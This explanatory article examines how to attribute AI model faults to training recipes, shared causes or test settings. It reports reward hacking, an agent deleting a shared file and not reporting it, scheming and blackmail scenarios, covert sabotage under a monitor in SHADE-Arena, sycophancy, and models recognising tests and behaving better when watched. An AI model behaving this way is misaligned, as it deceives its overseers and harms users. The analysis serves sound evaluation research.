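# Separating training-recipe effects from shared causes when comparing AI models from different developers

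## Why is it hard to say what causes a behaviour that several developers' models share?

Language models from different developers often have the same faults. For example, their chatbots flatter users, and their agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) cheat on the work people give them. Such a fault may come from a choice that each company made in training, from something that all the models have in common, or from the way the models were tested. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can reverse its own training choice but may be unable to remove a fault that comes from text or methods the whole industry relies on.

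Cheating is a well-measured case. Researchers usually call it reward hacking. The agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and doesn't do the real task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the independent evaluator METR, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code and disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant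 five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon come from three companies, yet their rates span only 7.2 percentage points, while the two Google models differ by 54.8 points. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, the gap can be larger than the one between the three companies' models, since Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Knowing the company does help predict a model's rate, as the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But each company makes many decisions about its models, and Google apparently made some of them differently from one model to the next.

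### The stages of training

Developers make those decisions at different stages of building a model. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Towards the end, many developers switch to a smaller, selected mix of data that often includes instructions and worked solutions. This phase is called mid-training. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant.

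Everything after that is post-training. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. These may come from people or from another model, called the teacher model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often comes next. The developer supplies pairs of answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically follows. The model attempts problems, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to acceptance. For a programming problem, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

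Developers vary this order and repeat stages. The largest companies publish little about their versions, though the open projects OLMo and Tülu release theirs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training recipe" for everything about training that a developer can control, including the network's architecture, the data and the random seeds that fix the chance elements of a run.

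Each stage has a purpose, but it can also produce a tendency that nobody wanted. If the people who compare answers in the DPO pairs tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter. If the check in RLVR accepts a program that merely tampers with the tests, the model may learn to tamper. Such a tendency is a byproduct disposition, which means that training produced it although it was not a goal. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent also comes from training, but the developer intended it.

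### The rival explanations

One explanation for the spread in Gray Swan's figures is that the companies trained their models differently in ways that affect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) favours a similar explanation in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes tests where models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model AISI checked tried to break the rules at least some of the time, and more capable models did so no more or less often than weaker ones. AISI concluded that the specifics of training, including the training meant to align a model with its developer's intentions, substantially shape cheating.

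That argument counts against only one alternative explanation, that cheating simply rises or falls with ability. The models could still share a cause that doesn't depend on their ability, and some of the rates look like the result of one. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's model is only a little below three of OpenAI's.

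Shared causes come in two kinds, which biologists also distinguish. Two species may have the same trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, or because they evolved it separately under similar conditions.

Models can inherit a trait when their developers pretrain on the same web text, start from the same published weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), or train on the outputs of the same teacher model. According to unwire.hk's *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (2026), several Chinese companies have reportedly begun to train their own models on the outputs of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, after Anthropic and OpenAI made this harder to do with their models. Developers who tried it described the performance gains as limited so far. Still, if a tendency to take shortcuts can pass from teacher to student along with the answers, Gemini and the models trained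 on its outputs could share that tendency without any of these companies having chosen it.

The other kind of shared cause is the pressure of capability training, which requires no contact between companies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that training strengthens behaviour that scores well on some measure, which is nearly always a stand-in for what people want, such as user ratings in place of helpfulness or passing tests in place of working code. When the measure and the real aim differ, training can favour the measure. By October 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers have to design such training tasks carefully, or models will settle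 on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Gray Swan's explanation of cheating, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also points to this kind of cause.

It is unclear how strong the pressure is. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, describes training models against a deliberately insecure check, which the researchers expected the models to learn to exploit. Unless told to look for exploits, the models learned to do so very slowly if at all, at about a fifth of the speed at which they learned to earn reward. So reinforcement learning with a flawed check does not reliably produce cheating, at least at the scale EleutherAI tested. Either the training recipe must include something else, or the effect needs larger models or longer training.

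How models are tested also affects how often they cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that stricter instructions alone cut cheating on a set of security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models. The choice of tasks matters too. On CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the next-lowest model, Muse Spark 1.3, had a rate of 39%, with Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and ranked behind four OpenAI models. The two rankings do not cover the same models, because the CheatBench figures came out in October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2. But the same Claude model cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, and no difference in training can explain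 that.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Reinforcement learning might make every model more likely to cheat, one company's careful checks might undo most of that effect in its own models, and a lenient test might miss some of the cheating that remains.

### What it means for a recipe to have an effect

To say that some part of the recipe caused the cheating is to make a claim about a model that usually does not exist: the one that the same developer would have made by leaving that part out. König and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. Write ψ for a particular training recipe, *a* for a change to it, and *y* for the outcome of interest, such as the cheating rate. Then *y*(*a*) is the outcome with the change, *y*(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and the effect of the change is

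τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ].

The E stands for the expected value, an average over random variation that the developer cannot control. Suppose a developer's usual recipe gives models that cheat in 20% of runs on average, and the same recipe with better-protected coding tests gives models that cheat in 5%. For that recipe, the effect of protecting the tests is −15 percentage points. The same change would presumably have no effect for a developer whose reinforcement learning contains no coding tasks.

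Only one of the two terms is known for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 62.8% that Gray Swan measured for the model as Google trained it. To get the other, Google would have to retrain the model with only one thing changed, which König and colleagues consider too expensive at the scale of the leading models. A comparison between companies uses another model's rate in place of the missing term. For example, it takes GPT-6.2 Astra's rate as a guess at what Gemini 3.8 Flash would have done under a different training choice. But the two models differ in their data, size, post-training and much else, so the 62-point gap between their rates is the joint effect of all these differences. This definition counts size as part of the recipe, so even a difference caused by the recipe may not come from the part somebody suspects.

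A comparison of released models can only measure the effects of things that differ between them. If all 20 models in a test went through reinforcement learning on imperfect checks, no statistical analysis of their cheating rates can show what reinforcement learning did, because the test includes no model trained without it.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways a study can go wrong into four categories taken from the social sciences. All four apply to claims about cheating.

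Statistical validity concerns whether a measured number is reliable, given limited data. AISI's rates come from 475 runs per model, so if the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 1.2-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. Gray Swan's final figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can move it by as much as 4 points and could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the two Google models is much larger and requires different behaviour in at least 14 scenarios.

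Even a reliable number may lack internal validity, meaning that it doesn't reflect cause and effect. König and colleagues point out that newer models with a new architecture may do better on a benchmark without the architecture being the reason. Developers changed their training data over the same period, so release date is a confounder, a factor that influences both the thing compared and the outcome, creating a misleading association. Gemini 4 Neon is newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so anything else Google changed between the two generations could have caused the drop in cheating.

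External validity concerns whether a real effect carries over to the recipe that matters. Suppose a researcher removes all badly protected coding tasks from the training of a very small model and sees no change in cheating. The small model may have been too weak to find the loopholes, and the same removal might make a great difference in a model a hundred times larger. König and colleagues make the general point that if an ability emerges only above a certain size, experiments on smaller models cannot study it.

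The fourth kind, construct validity, concerns whether the study changed and measured the right things. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text several times to find out how much of such text a model memorises in pretraining. Repetition makes a model memorise more than the single pass that is usual in pretraining, so this shortcut overstates the privacy risk. Measurement can also go wrong because a term such as "cheating" is loosely defined. An agent that deletes a colleague's file and an agent that looks up the solution to a security puzzle on the internet have both broken a rule, but it is not obvious that the same disposition causes both.

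No cheap method is reliable on all four counts. Experiments on small models can show what causes a behaviour in those models, but the results may not hold for larger ones. Comparisons of released models include the large ones but leave the cause uncertain. König and colleagues warn that a study combining two methods accumulates the weaknesses of both.

### When a byproduct depends on the recipe

The definition of an effect lets us restate "the recipe is to blame" as a claim that an experiment could confirm. A byproduct disposition is recipe-dependent if some feasible change of recipe removes it and leaves the model about as capable as before. In the notation above, with *c* for capability, this means that some feasible change *a* makes E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] close to zero and keeps E[*c*(*a*) | ψ] close to E[*c*(∅) | ψ].

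The two conditions exclude fixes that weaken the model or are too expensive to use. A developer could get rid of cheating by stopping training early, but only because the model would then be too weak to find a loophole. Having experts inspect every training example by hand might also work, but no company could afford it. To count as having disappeared, a behaviour must fall below a set rate. For cheating, Gray Swan sets that rate very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. The behaviour must also disappear on more than one test, because a recipe might teach a model to behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

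One successful change of recipe is enough to prove the claim, but no number of failed changes can refute it, since the next one might work. So although GPT-6.2 Astra is only one row in the table, its 0.8% cheating rate is good evidence that some feasible recipe yields a frontier model that hardly ever cheats on Gray Swan's scenarios. That rate is also hard to reconcile with a theory that every capable model must cheat often on such tasks. It does not show which ingredient is responsible, or whether a rival could add that ingredient to its own recipe without making its model less capable.

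A byproduct can also depend on the training recipe and still have a shared cause. Suppose that five laboratories all train on programming tasks from one supplier, and that in these tasks the model can edit the file containing the tests. All five models learn to edit the file, and each cheats in 30% of runs. A sixth laboratory then locks the file, changes nothing else, and gets an equally skilled model that cheats in 1% of runs. The sixth model shows that most of the cheating can be avoided without reducing programming skill, although an observer who saw only the first five might conclude that any model with strong programming skills will cheat.

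The observer was wrong to count five laboratories as five separate trials. Suppose half of all workable recipes avoided cheating. If the laboratories had chosen their recipes independently, the chance that all five would produce cheating models would be 1 in 32, so seeing all five do so would be strong evidence that fewer than half of recipes avoid it. But the laboratories shared a supplier, so they in effect made a single choice, and the chance was 1 in 2.

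Suppose a careless tester now evaluates the same five models, which all have an underlying cheating rate of 30%. The tester uses the first two through their makers' own apps, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) forbids shortcuts and lowers the rate to 8%. The third model gets no system prompt and one attempt at each task. The last two get three attempts, and the tester counts a task as cheated if the model cheated on any of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The tester therefore publishes rates of 8%, 8%, 30%, 66% and 66%. This spread is about as wide as the one in Gray Swan's real figures, but none of it comes from the models' training.

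## How much do system prompts and test settings change the comparison?

Real comparisons can mix models and settings in the same way as that invented tester. Write *y*(*m*, *s*) for the rate at which model *m* shows a behaviour under settings *s*, which include the system prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. A tester who runs model A under settings *s*₁ and model B under settings *s*₂ measures

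*y*(A, *s*₁) − *y*(B, *s*₂) = [*y*(A, *s*₁) − *y*(B, *s*₁)] + [*y*(B, *s*₁) − *y*(B, *s*₂)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two models under the same settings. The second is the effect of the settings on B and does not involve A. For the careless tester, the first bracket was zero, so the whole spread came from the second. The first bracket can change with the choice of *s*₁, because the same setting may affect one model more than the other.

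### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) published a report on its own tests the same day. Both companies have released many newer models since, but the two reports describe the test settings in enough detail to show how they affected the results.

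The exercise covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, and the two Claude models can do either. The testers used the companies' developer APIs, not the ChatGPT or Claude apps, and each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools were built for.

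In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help without refusing audited each model by playing the user in long simulated conversations that started from 250 seed prompts. An ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts. Anthropic ran its own models without extended thinking, its name for written reasoning. On most measures, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. The most worrying form, encouraging a user's apparent delusions, was especially common in one model from each company, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

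OpenAI switched reasoning on for the Claude models by default. The Claude models were best at following a system prompt when the user pushed against it. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more false answers. o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or excuse a forbidden request. OpenAI also ran 13 scheming scenarios, in which an agent could, for example, break a promise to its supervisor or falsely report that it had finished an impossible task. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the companies.

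Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted readers to treat these results as a ranking. Bowman and colleagues emphasized broad impressions over precise comparison, partly because Anthropic had more access to its own models and more experience with them. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against sweeping claims.

### Products, filters and system prompts

A chatbot app combines a model with instructions and filters, many of which are absent when the model is tested through an API. API tests will therefore usually find a higher rate of harmful answers than app users encounter, and the gap may differ between developers. One company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another leaves its model permissive and blocks dangerous answers with a separate filter. Users of the two apps would see similar answers, but the second company's model would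 do far worse in an API test. Testing the apps would hide the difference in training. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards they did not test may block many of the misuses they found.

A system prompt can suppress a behaviour or encourage it. The stricter instructions suppressed cheating on Kouremetis's security tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were permissive, most notably when the auditor gave them a system prompt that encouraged cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic also changed Claude's own system prompts around the time of the exercise and expected this to reduce the impact of sycophancy on many users. Anyone who compared the apps before and after that change could have mistaken its effect for better training.

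Outsiders often do not know which system prompt a product uses. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them unverified leaks or reconstructions. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy, but these shares are rough because it was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a check. For five Claude models, they could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and the extra text was mostly about tools. If the leaks are genuine, a tester who adds the published prompt to an API model reproduces only a small part of the product's instructions. Patsakis and colleagues did not test how much the missing text changes behaviour.

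The same collection suggests that a system prompt can be a shared cause. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also occur in the prompt for Cline, another vendor's coding agent. If both assistants took the same shortcut, the shared instructions could be the reason, even if the underlying models had nothing in common.

xAI's chatbot Grok is a documented case in which a changed prompt altered a deployed model. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. An update the night before had brought outdated instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, which means that it removed or changed parts of the prompt to see which of them mattered, and traced the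 behaviour to three lines. These told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The ablations are better evidence than the timing, because other things had changed too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that new instructions also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. But the ablations come from a company's account of its own failure, and it is more convenient for a company to blame a line in a prompt than a model that would need retraining. The three lines might also have had little effect on a model trained differently, in which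 case the cause was the combination of prompt and model.

A tester could not have reproduced the episode from public documents. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, after an unauthorised change made the bot give a set response on a political topic. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of the published prompts. By 15 July xAI had changed the prompt again to stop Grok 4 from searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Because a product's prompt can change while its model name stays the same, test results need to include the date as well as the model name.

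### Reasoning, tools and retries

Anthropic tested Claude with reasoning off and OpenAI usually tested it with reasoning on, so their Claude results come from different conditions. This difference is hard to correct for because reasoning doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. In another test, where the model had to act as a maths tutor and resist students who wanted the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin.

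o3 reasoned in Anthropic's tests and Claude did not, so some of o3's good showing may come from that setting. If reasoning reduces sycophancy, the comparison was unfair to Claude, and if it has the effect that it had on Opus 4's scheming, the comparison flattered Claude. Neither report settles this. Nor does switching reasoning on and off show what it does to a model to be trained to reason, a question that calls for models built from a common base.

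In Anthropic's main test, models wrote their tool calls into the conversation in a simple text format built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts, most often by announcing a tool call and then ending their turn without making it. These errors can lower a measured rate of harm, because an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything by email. They could also raise a measured rate of deception if the grader mistakes a failed call for a lie. Bowman and colleagues think the errors complicate their tests of deception and self-preservation but leave the results on sycophancy and misuse largely intact.

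Test settings can have a large effect on a comparison, as Bowman and colleagues' sabotage test shows. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while another model watches. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful task much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap to general competence under their setup, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns and could have handicapped o3 and o4-mini in particular. OpenAI's models may have looked safer than they were because the test made them less capable.

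Removing a feature from every model can also affect them unequally. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, a separate channel for the application builder's instructions, but Claude does not. OpenAI left it out of the tutor test to make the comparison more direct. With it included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75, so leaving it out made OpenAI's models look weaker than they would be in a well-built application. In the factual tests, no model could browse the web. OpenAI suggests that this may put its models at a greater disadvantage because they are trained on the assumption that they can browse.

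Retries raise a measured rate when a single success is enough to count, as they did for the careless tester. Anthropic and OpenAI handled them differently. Anthropic's auditor could rephrase a request or offer a pretext when the model refused, and some harmful answers came only after several tries. OpenAI ran each scheming scenario 100 times and reported the average, and more runs make an average more precise without inflating it.

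### Who writes the test and who grades it

To test conflicts between system prompt and user, testers at OpenAI searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail. OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word on other models. This selection biases the comparison against the models used in the search. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that broke model A, model B will fail on about 10 of them. The test then shows failure rates of 100% and 10% for two equally robust models. The actual bias is smaller than in this example because models share many weaknesses and the testers worked with several versions. But Claude's win on this test is still weak evidence that Claude is better at obeying system prompts in general, and OpenAI called the result expected.

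The scheming scenarios have a similar history, since OpenAI developed almost all of them against its smaller reasoning models, starting with o3-mini. The tie between the companies might therefore hide an advantage for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's best-known scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone or leak documents, are slanted the other way because Anthropic designed them around Claude's known faults. GPT-4.1 did roughly as badly on them as the Claude Sonnet models. o3 and o4-mini needed a modified version, so their blackmail rates of 9% and 1% are not comparable with the rest.

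A company that writes a test can also favour its own models, for example by having trained them on similar cases. Some models' reasoning included statements that a scenario looked like a test, which may have changed their later behaviour.

Even within Anthropic's half, the results depended on the auditing agent. Bowman and colleagues ran a second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which received no list of scenarios and tried many short conversations instead of a few long ones. With this agent, over 50 runs on each model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

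The choice of test questions can also bias the comparison. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 dilemmas that each set two values, such as fairness and profit, against each other. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as the others. But the list of values came from conversations with Claude, and the judges were mostly Claude models, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Dilemmas built from the values Claude expresses most may well exaggerate how much Claude differs from other models.

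OpenAI tested models on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an automatic grader placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained the landlord's duties under housing law, but the grader marked its answer as a failure. Such mistakes were more common for the Claude models, so a larger test would have measured the same false gap more precisely instead of removing it.

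Graders from different developers also disagree. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published rules. The graders' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A Claude judge might favour Claude. Anthropic's tests hid the identity of the model being scored, except in rare cases where a model named itself, but the judge could still have given higher scores to a familiar style. Such a bias cannot explain why o3 did so well, but it could have widened the gap between Claude and GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

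### Can settings matter more than the model?

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the two influences in the same study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, under six conditions. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the others, it also received a clinician's explanation, the same explanation with a distracting sentence added, or material from one of three kinds of search. The researchers then divided up the variance, a measure of how widely the results spread.

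| Share of variance explained by | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Model family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Interaction of the two | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Remainder | 42% | 43% | 37% |

High-risk errors are wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement. Dangerous overconfidence means consistently giving risky wrong answers when asked repeatedly. On all three measures, the condition explained at least twice as much as the family did.

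The split depends heavily on which conditions the researchers included. The clinicians wrote their explanations knowing the correct answer, and Wind and colleagues treat them as an upper limit that no real deployment would reach. With those explanations, average accuracy was 94.1%, or 92.5% with the distracting sentence. In the other four conditions it lay between 73.5% and 78.1%. Without the two conditions that pointed to the answer, the condition's share of the variance in accuracy would fall from 43% to about 3%. (This estimate uses the published averages and assumes that models differ at least as much in the remaining four conditions as they do on average in all six.)

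"Model family" covers only some of the differences between models. The remainder in the table is the differences between models of the same family under the same condition, and these models range in size from very small to very large. Counting those differences would bring the models' share close to that of the conditions, or above it. Another reason not to apply the result to flattery or cheating is that a radiology error often comes from missing knowledge, which a good explanation supplies, while a model that flatters its user may already know that the user is wrong.

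*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety audits in Norwegian, found the opposite order. An auditor model questioned the model under test, a judge model graded the conversation, and the researchers varied all three. The model under test had the largest effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. This statistic compares each factor's variance with the variance that no factor explains, so the three values need not add up to 1 and are not directly comparable with the radiology percentages. Some of the tested models were versions with their ability to refuse removed, but the order was similar without them. The study used only eight scenarios and did not vary the system prompt or the evidence, both of which Wind and colleagues varied. Neither study gives a general ratio, because each split depends on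 the models and settings the researchers chose.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

One remedy is to run every model under the same *s*. This shows which model behaves better in that particular system, which is what a buyer would want to know. Gautam and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing models. They treat any change to the scenarios, auditor, judge or number of runs as creating a new instrument, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

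Identical settings are unfair when they suit one model better, as Anthropic's text format suited Claude. Some settings also have no exact equivalent in another model. Claude has no developer message channel, for example, so keeping the developer message gives OpenAI's models an extra channel, but removing it to make the inputs alike takes away something they rely on.

The other remedy is to search for the settings that draw the most out of each model. For an unwanted behaviour, the tester compares the highest value of *y*(A, *s*) they can find with the highest value of *y*(B, *s*). This is useful for security because it shows how badly each model can behave when someone is determined to misuse it. For an ability such as sabotage, the search prevents a model from looking harmless just because the tool format is unfamiliar.

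The result depends on how hard and skilfully the tester searched for weaknesses. If Anthropic's staff spend years on Claude and a few weeks on GPT-4.1, they will probably find more of Claude's weaknesses, even if the two models are equally weak. Giving each model an equal search budget reduces this problem but does not remove the advantage of knowing one model better. A very strong search can also make models hard to compare. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safer models moved towards the bottom of the scale, and the differences between them collapsed.

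Running each model under several settings to see which differences persist is more useful for studying training. The 2025 exercise did some of this unintentionally. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in to harmful requests more readily than o3 in both Anthropic's long simulated conversations and OpenAI's disguised questions. The two tests had different authors and graders, and the gap in OpenAI's test remained clear after its staff allowed for grading errors, so any one test setting is unlikely to explain the difference. But all three are OpenAI models, so this well-supported difference is within a single developer.

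## Can contaminated or recognised tests create false differences between developers?

Giving every model the same prompts under the same settings does not guarantee a fair comparison. One model may have seen the test questions in training, may have read about how such tests work, or may notice during the run that it is probably in a test. Write *r*(*m*) for the rate at which model *m* shows a behaviour in ordinary use, and *b*(*m*) for the amount by which a test overstates that rate (a negative *b* means that it understates it). The measured difference between models A and B is then

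[*r*(A) − *r*(B)] + [*b*(A) − *b*(B)].

If the test distorts both models' scores equally, the second bracket is zero and the comparison still holds, although both models may look safer than they are. If it distorts one model's score more than the other's, it can create a gap between models that behave alike or hide a real difference.

### Test items in the training data

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the web text that developers train on. Suppose a fraction *L* of a test's harmful requests appeared in a model's training data together with refusals, and the model learned to refuse all of them. If it refuses a fraction *q* of unfamiliar harmful requests, its measured refusal rate is *L* + (1 − *L*)*q*. With half of the items leaked, a model that refuses 60% of unfamiliar harmful requests scores 80%, the same as an uncontaminated model that refuses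 80%. If both refuse 80% of unfamiliar harmful requests, the contaminated model scores 90% and the other scores 80%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage from 20 ability benchmarks in four public base models, from Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and their reference solutions, and one output preserved a typing error from the original. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

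The researchers then recomputed every score with the reproduced items marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while the other models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The adjusted score probably understates ERNIE's ability, because it might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. Its score without leakage presumably lies between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the adjusted averages of the other three models (75.0, 76.5 and 78.6). So neither ranking is good evidence of whether Baidu's recipe produces a more capable model than the other three.

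Leaked ability tests can also lead us to misjudge whether a fault such as cheating depends on the training recipe. We count a fault as recipe-dependent only if some change of recipe removes it and leaves the model about as capable as before. If a model's ability scores come partly from memorised test answers, a change that weakened the model could appear to leave its abilities intact.

Models can also learn a test's marking rules. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks on a command line and checks the results with tests the agent cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and says nothing about vocal ranges. When researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found signs of such knowledge in K3.1 Pro's normal work on 14.3% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for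 the earlier Kimi K3. An agent that knows what the hidden tests require has less reason to tamper with them, so it might cheat less often on the benchmark than in its users' own projects.

### Descriptions of tests in the training data

Training data can also describe how tests work without containing any of their items. Researchers publish papers about their blackmail scenarios and cheating tests, news sites report on them, and this text can end up in later pretraining data. A model trained on it could learn which answers evaluators count as safe and give such answers to test questions it has never seen.

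Knowledge about evaluations that a model acquires in training may make it score as safer, even if it never mentions being tested. This is how Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, summarise the result of *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues, 2026).

The distortion could then depend on when each developer collected its data. If one company's data ends before many articles about blackmail tests are published and another's ends after, the model with the later data might look safer for that reason alone. Once every developer has collected the same articles, all the models might do well on the published scenarios, and the results would no longer show real differences in how they treat users.

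### Recognition of a test while it runs

A model can recognise even an unpublished test from its form. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own runs came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, including those from two private OpenAI benchmarks, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Because the model was asked to look for tests, it may notice less while working on a task.

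Test recognition can make two models that behave differently look alike. Suppose model A helps with 2% of harmful requests in ordinary use and model B helps with 20%. If B refuses nearly everything when it detects a test, both may score about 2%.

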